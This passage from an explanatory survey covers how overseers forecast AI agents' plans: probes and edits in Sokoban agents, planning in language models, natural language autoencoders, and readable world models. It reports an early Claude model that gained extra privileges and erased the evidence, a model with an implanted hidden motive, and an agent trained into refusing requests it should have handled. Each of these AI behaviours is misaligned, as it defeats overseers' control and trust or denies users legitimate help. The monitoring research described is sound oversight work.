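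However, Chung and colleagues applied simulation only to DRC and IMPALA, so their comparison tests plan-reading and simulation on different agents. Some agents may be more predictable than others, and these probably differed in skill. In the 2023 tests, after 20 million frames, Thinker solved 88% of levels and DRC 80%, while no other agent, including MuZero and IMPALA, solved more than 21%. MuZero may have been stronger in the 2024 study, which reused Thinker's world model. A cleaner test would use both methods to forecast the same planning agent. That would take a lot of computation, because simulating five of Thinker's moves means running 19 imagined steps before each one, which comes to 100 model steps per run, counting the moves themselves.

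Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it, made the game randomly ignore the agent's moves (a "no-op"), and left the agent uncertain of its own position. In all three settings, forecasts based on the agent's plans were more robust than those based on simulation.

The reason is that MuZero and Thinker plan with the flawed model and share its errors, so their plans still show what they will do, as with the office robot and its outdated map. Thinker has also had the chance to learn which of its model's predictions to discount. DRC and IMPALA learned to play on real boards. In a flawed simulator, they respond to boards that may be wrong or impossible, and each wrong response leads to another board that the real agent will never see.

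For the marked tile the results were mixed, and neither method was clearly more robust. Whether the agent reaches the tile depends on how the world responds to its moves, so here a planner's mistaken model doesn't help the forecaster. If each move has a 10% chance of having no effect and the agent intends to reach the tile on its fifth move, it arrives on time with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Thinker's world model is deterministic, so a rollout in it, or a simulation in a similar model, would show the agent either arriving or not, rather than this probability. With either method, the forecasting network has to correct for this, and it can partly do so because it learns from what really happened.

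### Simulated robots

Roboticists have since used simulation in learned models on a much larger scale, mainly to test policies before deployment. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several such systems. In one, the Gemini Robotics team at Google evaluated its robot policies inside a simulator built on Veo, the company's video generator. Evaluators of this kind usually predict only whether the robot will succeed at the task.

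*WorldFailBench* (2026) is a stricter test of the simulators. It checks whether seven world models reproduce how a policy fails, at which stage of the task, and which changes to the scene turn success into failure. It found substantial gaps on object-handling tasks, some in simulation and some with a real humanoid robot. A world model can predict the right success rate but the wrong failures, for example by showing the robot dropping a cup that it never finds in reality. It can also make a policy look ready for use when a small change to the scene would make it fail. These errors are worse for an overseer than a uniform loss of accuracy, because the simulation is meant to reveal failures.

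One remedy is to measure the model's errors while the robot works and make the robot more cautious as they grow. *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this with a safety filter, a program that checks the robot's imagined futures and hands control to a cautious backup policy if they look dangerous. The filter adjusts the boundary between safe and unsafe according to the latest prediction errors. In the paper's tests, the adjusted filter had the fewest failures when the model had only its natural errors, with a success rate similar to that of other filters. When the researchers made the model's predictions systematically wrong, it also had the highest success rate. In one run, it prevented a failure by intervening earlier. This works only if the errors appear before the danger does, which in Sokoban might mean noticing a wrong prediction several moves before the push that makes the puzzle unsolvable.

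### The same choice with language models

The overseer of a language model that reasons before answering faces a similar choice, but here simulation needs no world model. Only the model's next sentence follows each sentence of its reasoning, so the overseer can save the text so far and have the model finish it many times, though this takes a lot of compute. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, did this for four models and six kinds of behaviour, such as refusing a request or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. They generated ten answers to each prompt, cut each answer off after every sentence, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut, which comes to 400 completions for a 40-sentence answer.

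The effort shows that models make some decisions late. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to different behaviour on different tries. In one example, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a request if its reasoning opened with "Okay" and a 40% chance if it opened with "Alright", so an overseer had no settled decision to read before the model wrote its first word.

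Kortukov and colleagues used the completions to train probes that estimate the same probabilities directly from the model's activity. The probes picked the likelier of two behaviours 64% to 91% of the time, and scored above 70% in 20 of 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The lowest score is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The probes did best on refusals. Their estimated probabilities were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusal, hidden instructions and flattery, and by 20 to 30 for multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking wealth.

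Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened, were much worse at forecasting it, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning. A detector that recognises a harmful act may therefore not give early warning of it.

When a language model acts in an environment, its next move depends on observations that neither it nor the overseer has yet. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to forecast their own coming actions without seeing the observations in between, to make them better at their tasks. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, the success rate rose from 64.5% to 72.5% when the agent forecast its current action and the next two. Forecasting the next four gave a slightly smaller gain, because actions further ahead depend more on what the agent observes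 in the meantime. Success rates don't measure forecast accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how far ahead an overseer can predict an agent's actions.

Their method would also need changing before an overseer could use it, because the forecaster learns only from successful runs. In a test of airline customer service, the easiest tasks called for a refusal, so most early successes were refusals. Training on them taught the agent to refuse requests it should have carried out, and its success rate fell from 26.2% to 16.2%. When Yu and colleagues included failed runs, the agent's reward dropped to zero within a few steps, because learning to predict failures also taught it to fail. An overseer can avoid this by keeping the forecaster separate from the agent, as Chung and colleagues did.

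A separate forecaster still learns from past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two agents with different internal models can behave identically in every recorded situation and choose differently in a new one. Chung and colleagues tested their network on new levels, but kept the rules, the agents and the kind of level the same. The network learned from thousands of examples, and a person looking at the same rollouts might do better or worse.

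## Finding plans inside a Sokoban agent that has no separate world model

DRC is the Sokoban agent whose hidden activity only modestly helped Chung and colleagues' forecasting network. It learned the game by trial and error and has no separate world model for an overseer to inspect, but it contains a plan that a person can read square by square. Researchers found this plan by guessing what form it would take. When they altered the plan, the agent followed the altered version. Language models also choose some words in advance, but they plan less far ahead, and the tools for reading those choices are less reliable.

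### Three layers, three ticks

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that DeepMind published in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a network layer whose memory forms a grid, and it updates each square from the squares around it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent with three such layers. Before every move, the agent runs all three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick". Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board.

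There were already signs that DRC uses this computation to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues report that its solve rate improves by 4.7% when it has to process the opening position ten times before moving. In the 2023 talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso guessed that such a network holds candidate plans and an evaluation of each, and that probes might find them. But extra time could also help a network that relies on complex rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

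### An arrow on every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would keep track of two facts about each square:

- from which side the agent will next step onto it, if ever
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if ever

Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can fill in the right answers until the level is over. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes, labelled every square in hindsight, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's memory. Each fact has five possible answers (four directions and "never"). For each answer k, a probe learns a list of 32 weights, w_k, and computes

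score of k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers stored at the square and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The answer with the highest score wins. Such a small probe has little room to solve a Sokoban level by itself. Probes that saw the raw board instead of the agent's memory did far worse, which suggests that the agent had done the work. Adding the memory of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so each part of the plan sits at the square it concerns.

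Together, the answers form a map of arrows. An overseer could start at a box, follow the arrows, and see whether they lead to a target or into a corner. The map sometimes lacks a necessary arrow. It also records only the next use of each square, so it doesn't give the order of the moves or show whether the agent will cross a square twice.

Bush and colleagues also watched the map change from tick to tick. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent planned a direct route, apparently found it blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target. These examples are hand-picked, but a larger test also suggests that the agent's search improves with time. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those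 ticks, the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better. An overseer could therefore get a more accurate reading of the plan by making the agent pause first, although the pause also makes the agent play better.

The agent sometimes gives itself this time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a DRC network walks in circles at the start of a level while its plan gets longer and better. Someone watching only the moves might think it was lost. The researchers could use the plan to predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, ten times as far as Chung and colleagues tested.

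### Changing the plan to see if the agent follows

A plan that a probe can read might have no influence on the agent's behaviour. To test for this, Bush and colleagues added w_k, the probe's weights for answer k, to the agent's memory at chosen squares. This raises the score of answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive, so the probe's reading must shift, but the agent's behaviour might not change.

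The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box to a target. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

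| Layer altered | Agent redirected | With random vectors | Box redirected | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points in the agent levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long one. The plan vectors should therefore be compared with the random vectors rather than with zero, and by that standard the evidence is weakest for box plans in the first layer. The 200 levels also come from only 25 puzzles, which limits their variety. Still, the plan vectors did better than the random ones in all six comparisons, and in the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan also switched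 to the long route. The agent therefore seems to have replanned rather than stumbled onto another path.

### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque and colleagues later found that an overseer can read DRC's plans without probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers at every square, one per "channel". By inspecting all 96 channels, they identified 59 *path channels*, most of which represent a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some path channels store moves for later. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, one of these channels holds the second move until the first is over.

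Erasing the path channels' memory of the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's action by editing either the channels or the directions that earlier probes had found. For box movement, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and editing the probe directions worked 82.5%. For agent movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%, both low partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The researchers attribute the difference between the methods to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This doesn't hurt forecasts while the correlation holds, but an overseer can't rely on the correlation in an unfamiliar situation.

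With the channels labelled, the researchers could read parts of the planning method from the network's weights. The network starts short stretches of path next to boxes and targets. If the "box right" channel is high on one square, the weights raise it on the next square to the right, where the box would land. A matching set of weights extends paths backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value travels back along the path and erases it, so another path can take its place. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

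These weights contain a piece of a transition function, since they encode where a box ends up after a push. DRC therefore has part of a world model, mixed in with its planner, which fits the theoretical result that a sufficiently capable agent must encode such a model somewhere. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level, which is good evidence that the researchers understood what the weights do.

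The DRC agent's path channels don't record the length of a route, even though training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect the box to the target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. An overseer who wrongly assumed that the agent minimises steps would usually predict its route correctly, but would miss cases like that one.

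### What made Sokoban easy

The account is still partial because 21 channels have no label, though the main findings held up in four more networks. A more serious problem for an overseer is that the researchers could easily guess to look for direction of movement, since the agent in Sokoban can only walk and push. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In the office, a probe trained on "which corridor next?" could reveal that the robot is heading past the vase, but not that the robot predicts it will break the vase. The training labels also come from recorded behaviour, so there are none for a kind of plan that the agent has never carried out.

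The plan was also easier to find because a ConvLSTM's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square's part of it. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

Designers may be able to make up for some of this by training networks to be readable. In a toy experiment, small transformers had to keep track of their position on a grid they couldn't see directly. Training them to predict further ahead raised a probe's success at finding their position from about 0.71 to 0.95. But the networks needed their position for the task, so this isn't evidence about hidden goals, which a network might have reason to represent less plainly.

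### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model has no board to map, and it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that it can still choose a word well before writing it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. At the line break, before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit". It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

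The change in the earlier words matters because predictability alone is weak evidence of a plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They call it planning only when an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, when asked what to call someone who handles financial records, a model that already represents "accountant" internally should write "an" rather than "a". Among the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably, and the smallest always wrote "a". Strengthening the representation of the planned word made the models that had failed much more likely to write "an".

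Rhymes were harder. Steering the 14-billion-parameter model towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the line leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models represent a rhyme in advance but rarely plan a line around it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, instead call implicit planning universal, after steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line and the last word of each couplet, then had the model complete what was left. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading towards it.

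The disagreement is partly about what standard to use. A slight lean towards the rhyme is enough to beat chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen required the steered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original did. Both studies included Qwen-3 models and found that planning increases with model size. A reasonable reading is that small models prepare weakly for a rhyme and larger ones prepare more strongly.

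An overseer also has to know where a model keeps its plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and the probes succeeded on the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept attending to the last word of the first line. In those two models, the probes could predict the rhyme from activity that the models weren't using, so an overseer who tried to stop a plan by editing that activity would fail. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

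### How far ahead there is anything to read

A model that writes longer reasoning doesn't seem to plan further ahead internally. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 kinds of task to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its written reasoning. One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probes could roughly predict the answer from early activity. So for problems that need several steps, the answer may not exist inside the model until it has written most of the steps, and an overseer learns more from the text than from an early probe.

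Plans that an agent has stated can also leave only a brief trace. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studies language-model agents on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The trace of a plan in the agents' hidden states shrank about fourfold between the first and second action after they stated it. In a simpler setting, where models generated random samples, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that signs of later tokens weaken sharply the further ahead those tokens are. But the signs strengthened as the model produced more output, probably because it increasingly stuck to the pattern it had begun. These results favour reading an agent shortly before it acts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that does this, reading a model's activity over the last 32 tokens before the model decides whether to use a tool.

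### Turning hidden activity into sentences

A natural language autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance, as Bush and colleagues had to. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers, h, into a short text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone, producing ĥ. Training minimizes the squared difference ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry much of the information in h.

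Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the carrot couplet. At the line break, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time. The explanation also contained phrases that were not in the prompt, including one about a white jacket. The paper advises reading such explanations for their themes and confirming them by other means.

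This weakness is serious for an overseer, who may need to know whether a particular statement is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with a model acting as the monitor. The monitor matched explanations to the right activity in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activity. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the true explanation with one to four claims falsified, the monitor chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So a monitor could learn that an agent is thinking about a file transfer and still be unsure whether the agent means to send the file or delete it.

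The method has still been useful for investigating models. Anthropic had automated auditors look for the hidden motive of a model trained to have one. They found it 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, in both cases without seeing the training data that had implanted the motive. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts another investigation, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, but this explained an act that had already happened. Live monitoring would take a lot of computation, because the autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each point it reads.

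Bazzani and Mossing improved the method by feeding it activity from many layers and earlier positions, and by rewarding true claims near the end of training. On Qwen3-8B, this made the texts more accurate and better at several tasks. It didn't help with telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing note that Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in 2026. Several tools for reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suspect the activations may contain little information about such alternatives. If so, an overseer who wants to know how a model would respond to a different prompt is better off running it on that prompt.

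## Atari agents that model the game as objects and rules

Researchers had to guess how the DRC network represented its plan before they could find it. Some designers avoid this guesswork by building the agent's world model from terms people already use, such as a ball's position and velocity. In PoE-World, the main example here, an overseer can read every rule in the model and the route the agent intends to take. But the rules for one game fill more than 4,000 lines of code, and the PoE-World paper does not test whether reading them helps anyone predict the agent.

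### From a screen to a list of objects

An object-centric model turns each screen into a list of objects. In Pong, the list might contain a ball at position (80, 52) with velocity (+2, −1), and two paddles with their own positions and velocities. The model then predicts the next list instead of the next picture. This makes small objects harder to lose, because even the Breakout ball that MuZero's decoder left out would have its own entry.

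Lu and colleagues, who found poor world models inside strong Pong agents, tried a milder version of this idea. They marked the ball in the training screens and added a penalty for drawing that region wrongly. For four of the five designs, new policies trained inside the improved models scored 6 to 12 points higher in real Pong, though even the best policy lost narrowly on average.

Objects also affect each other, and the simplest sign of this is contact. Each object has a bounding box, so a program can check whether the player's box touches a ladder's. The model can then learn what tends to change when two types of object touch.

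### Multiplying rules together

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the rules. GPT-4o receives text descriptions of short stretches from a demonstration lasting less than a minute. For each change in an object, it suggests several possible causes and writes each one as a small Python program. For example, if the player's vertical speed changes while it is touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, either could be the cause, so GPT-4o writes a rule for each.

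Each rule predicts one attribute of one type of object, such as the player's horizontal speed. PoE-World turns the prediction into probabilities by putting most of the probability on the predicted value and spreading the rest over the others. If a rule's condition isn't met, all values get the same probability. PoE-World then combines the rules as a *product of experts*:

p(next | history) = (1/Z) · p₁(next | history)^θ₁ · p₂(next | history)^θ₂ · …

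Here pᵢ is the probability according to rule i, θᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable, with a penalty on large weights, and deletes rules whose weight is below 0.01. It repeats this as the agent collects more experience.

Take a ball that is moving right at speed 2 and has just touched a paddle. One rule predicts that a ball keeps its speed, and another that a ball touching a paddle reverses. Suppose only three speeds are possible, each rule puts 0.8 on its own prediction, and the "keep going" rule has weight 1 and the "bounce" rule weight 2:

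| Next speed | "Keep going" | "Bounce" | Product, with "bounce" squared | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 88% |

The model therefore predicts a bounce. Away from the paddle, the "bounce" rule gives each speed a probability of one third and has no effect, so the ball keeps going with a probability of 80%.

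Such rules only approximate the game's physics. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the model predicts a generic fall instead of the exact landing. GPT-4o therefore also wrote *hard constraints* for this game, such as requiring the player's feet to be level with the top of a platform. The model rules out any scene that satisfies none of these constraints.

### Reaching the key with a model that is usually wrong

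Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the player needs at least 100 actions to reach a key worth 100 points. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map that has more ladders and skulls. They gave PoE-World no demonstration of either new version.

They compared it with WorldCoder, in which a language model writes the whole world model as one program, and with PPO, a standard learning method that uses no world model. PoE-World and WorldCoder trained for at most 3,000 steps after the demonstration:

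| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned quickly but still lost badly at Pong. The researchers ran the planner three times on each world model and counted the repeats as part of training, so the scores of 100 overstate how reliably the planner succeeded. Only five of nine runs reached the key in the original game, and four of nine in the altered one.

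The successful model was strikingly inaccurate. On 1,000 frames of random play, it predicted the whole next list correctly 31% of the time in Montezuma's Revenge and 43% in the altered version. It did better on single attributes of moving objects, at 76% and 83%. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a model with 31% accuracy would get ten frames in a row right about once in 120,000 attempts.

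The agent can manage with such a model because it keeps observing the real game and can replan when its plan stops working. Many errors are also harmless, such as a skull slightly out of place on the far side of the room. An overseer who wants to predict where the player will be in 100 frames can't use later screens to correct the forecast, so the overseer needs a more accurate model than the agent does.

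Average accuracy also doesn't capture the errors that matter most for planning. Without the hard constraints, the accuracy of the two versions hardly changed (30% and 43%), but only two of nine runs of each reached the key. Nine runs is a small sample, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues plausibly suggest that the constraints make bad predictions usable without making them correct.

Neural agents can also do well with a poor world model. Lu and colleagues extended their Pong test to 26 Atari games and four agents. New policies trained inside the frozen world models scored lower than the original agent in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent.

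### Readable rules and a readable model

WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge has fewer than 100 lines. A person could read all of it in a few minutes, but would wrongly conclude that the player can fly and fire bullets. PoE-World's model describes the game much better, but it has 4,000 lines, and few people would read them all.

Length is one difficulty, and interaction between the rules is another. Read alone, the "keep going" rule implies that balls pass through paddles. The "bounce" rule contains the exception, and it overrides "keep going" only because of its weight. If GPT-4o wrote a second copy of "keep going", also with weight 1, the probability of a bounce would fall from 88% to just under 50% until PoE-World refitted the weights, even though the text of the "bounce" rule hadn't changed. To tell what a rule does, a reader therefore has to find every other rule that applies to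 the same attribute at that moment. A rule with a low weight may still be important, since several copies of it may share the weight.

A readable rule can also be wrong about the cause. If the ladder and the unidentified object always appear together, we can't tell from the data which one changes the player's speed. A model that has the wrong one will still predict well until a new level separates them.

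On the other hand, an overseer can break down any single prediction exactly. In the example, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of a bounce because the "bounce" rule multiplies them by 64 and the "keep going" rule divides them by 8. A program could list every rule that applied and how much each one shifted the odds. The list would usually be short, because each rule covers only one attribute of one type of object. It would help an overseer find out why the model predicts a bounce, but it would help much less with checking that 4,000 lines contain no dangerous mistake, and it couldn't reveal a rule that GPT-4o never wrote.

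### The route to the key

PoE-World's plan is easier to read than its world model. The planner builds a map in which each point is a contact, such as "player touches ladder", and connects two points if it can find a way from one to the other in the world model. It then picks the path that reaches the goal in the fewest connections. An overseer can read this path as a short list of subgoals, such as getting from a platform to a ladder and then to the key. A separate search looks for the button presses that reach each subgoal.

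The overseer would also know the goal, because people supply it, as *One Life to Learn* (2025) points out. This is more than the overseer in the office had, and in principle it is enough to forecast the agent's actions by running its planner. The forecast would still be uncertain, because in Montezuma's Revenge the agent replans only 40% of the time when its current plan stops working, and the same world model can lead to different scores.

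The map can also contain connections that don't exist in the real game. When the agent tries a route that uses one, it fails, deletes the connection and looks for another route. The list of subgoals is therefore better evidence of what the agent will attempt than of what will happen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not test how well the list predicts either.

They also used the world model to train a PPO policy before it played the real game. This cut the number of steps it needed in the real game to beat random moves from a million to 200,000. But the policy chooses actions directly, so an overseer would have the same 4,000 lines to read and no planned route to inspect.

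### Simple motions without a language model

*AXIOM*, by contrast, describes an agent that learns objects and their behaviour from pixels, without a language model or a neural network. *AXIOM* (2025) explains the agent's four parts:

- One part groups pixels into objects by colour and position, and adds an object when the existing ones explain some pixels badly.
- Another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
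- A third holds a collection of simple motions, such as "ball in free flight" or "paddle moving left". Each is a linear formula, new state = D · old state + b, which any object can use.
- The last part predicts which motion comes next and what reward follows, given the object's position, speed and type, the nearest other object, and the agent's action.

A bounce is then a switch from one simple motion to another when the ball comes close to the paddle. Every 500 frames, the agent tries to merge similar cases. For instance, after a few penalties for missing the ball at different places, it can learn that it gets a penalty when the ball reaches anywhere along the bottom of the screen.

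The agent plans by imagining many sequences of actions and favouring those with high expected reward and high *information gain*, meaning that they should teach it something about how objects behave. An overseer who knew only the reward would sometimes predict the wrong action, because the agent may accept a penalty to learn. *AXIOM* reports that this exploration slowed progress in some games, such as Gold. Information gain influences the agent's choices less as training goes on, so reward should become a better guide to its plans.

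A test compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and BBF, an agent without a world model, on ten simple games with a budget of 10,000 steps each. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, tied for first in two, and came last in two, Cross and Drive. The games were made for this test and use single-coloured shapes, so they are easier to divide into objects than Atari games.

For one of these games, Impact, *AXIOM* shows 32 imagined future steps as coloured objects moving across the screen, next to a map of where the agent predicts rewards and penalties. An overseer could see where the agent predicts the ball will go and which places it is likely to avoid. This shows a plan more clearly than MuZero's latent states do, but the illustration does not test whether people can use it to forecast the agent's behaviour.

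Another experiment shows a practical benefit of a readable model. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through training, the agent treated them as new types and its score dipped while it relearned their behaviour. The researchers could see how the model identified objects, so they set it to use shape alone, and the agent's performance recovered.

### One program checked against the real game

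*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to modeling the game as a single program. It selects the most informative moments from recorded play, such as contacts and disappearances, and gives them to a language model with a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout. The language model writes a complete simulator that can run and draw the game by itself. If two rules conflict, the order of the code determines which one applies, so a reader doesn't have to work it out from weights. Single programs have also worked well as models of board and card games.

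A language model also does the planning, and in the main tests the same model wrote the program. Before each decision, it gets a table of the simulator's predicted position for every object if the player holds each possible action for a fixed number of frames (8 in most games). An overseer could read the same table, but it doesn't show which action the planner will choose. It also covers only one action ahead, so it contains no route like PoE-World's.

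Dong and colleagues tested these previews by holding the same action in the real game from the same starting point. A preview counted as correct only if the player ended up on exactly the predicted pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, with Qwen3-Coder as the planner, previews of the chosen action were correct 48.7% of the time for Mind-Studio and 0.3% for PoE-World. Across all available actions, the figures were 25% for Mind-Studio and 12% for PoE-World.

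This doesn't show that PoE-World's complete system is that much worse. Its own planner was too slow for the test, so Dong and colleagues connected its rules to their language-model planner. Both systems also completed five of the game's eight subgoals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, all eight were completed with every source of previews, including one whose previews of the chosen action were never exactly right. Progress in the game is therefore weak evidence that a model's previews are accurate.

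Accuracy also varied widely between actions, which the average does not show. With Qwen3-Coder, Mind-Studio's previews in Montezuma's Revenge were right 99% of the time for standing still and about half the time for walking left or right, but almost never for climbing or jumping. Some of the wrong previews may have been off by only a pixel, but an overseer who wanted to know whether a jump would clear a skull could not have relied on the previews.

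Mind-Studio was even less accurate in unfamiliar situations. Without a planner, its accuracy on the recorded action was 51% on the play used to write the program and 16% on random play. The test checks only the player's position. The program is deterministic, so it can't show that an enemy might move either way. Dong and colleagues tested the world model's outcome forecasts more directly than the other two projects did, but did not test whether a reader could forecast the planner's choice.

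### What the detector misses

All three systems depend on something that finds the objects. PoE-World and Mind-Studio use OCAtari, a program that works out objects' positions from the game's memory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which they say is why they couldn't test on the full set of Atari games. Some of the bounding boxes were wrong. If a box is slightly too small, two objects may never count as touching, so the rules about their contact never apply.

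Other important facts are not in the game's memory. For Montezuma's Revenge, Dong and colleagues list the edges of platforms, the places where the player can get onto a ladder, and the distance at which a skull kills. Mind-Studio has to infer these from recorded play or get them from the description file. Without that file, its accuracy at predicting one step ahead fell from 46% to 24%.

If the office robot's detector had no category for vases, none of its rules could include the vase, and the overseer would get no more warning than from a value-equivalent model that omits the vase. AXIOM is less prone to this problem because it creates objects from unexplained pixels instead of using a fixed list. But it learns about types, motions and interactions only from moving objects. A stationary vase would appear in its list of objects, but the agent would not have learned how the vase behaves.

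An overseer can guard against such gaps by comparing the list with the original screen. That works for a vase, but not for things without a clear outline. In slides on PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that "not everything is nice objects" and that their method relies heavily on contact between objects. A slippery floor or a draught would be hard to describe this way. Board games avoid most of these difficulties because the program can receive the complete position and the rules involve only what is on the board.

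## Game rules written as code by a language model

A language model can write the whole world model for a board or card game as a short program. An overseer can read this program, run it, and find the agent's goal in it, because the payoffs are part of the rules. But a program can pass every test and still lack a rule that decides games. Even a perfect program doesn't show why a tree search ranks one move above another.

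In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game's rules and the records of five matches played with random moves. Gemini wrote the game as a Python program, and a tree search used the program to choose moves. In nine of the ten games tested, this agent did at least as well as Gemini did when it chose moves directly.

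### What the program contains

Gemini has to write functions that answer the following questions:

- Which moves are legal in this position?
- What position does a given move lead to?
- Whose turn is it, or is the game over?
- What payoff does each player get?
- What can each player see?
- If some cards are hidden, what could have happened so far, given what one player has seen?

Dice rolls and deals count as moves by an extra player called "chance", so the functions for the game's rules are deterministic. The last function on the list is the exception because it picks a possible history at random.

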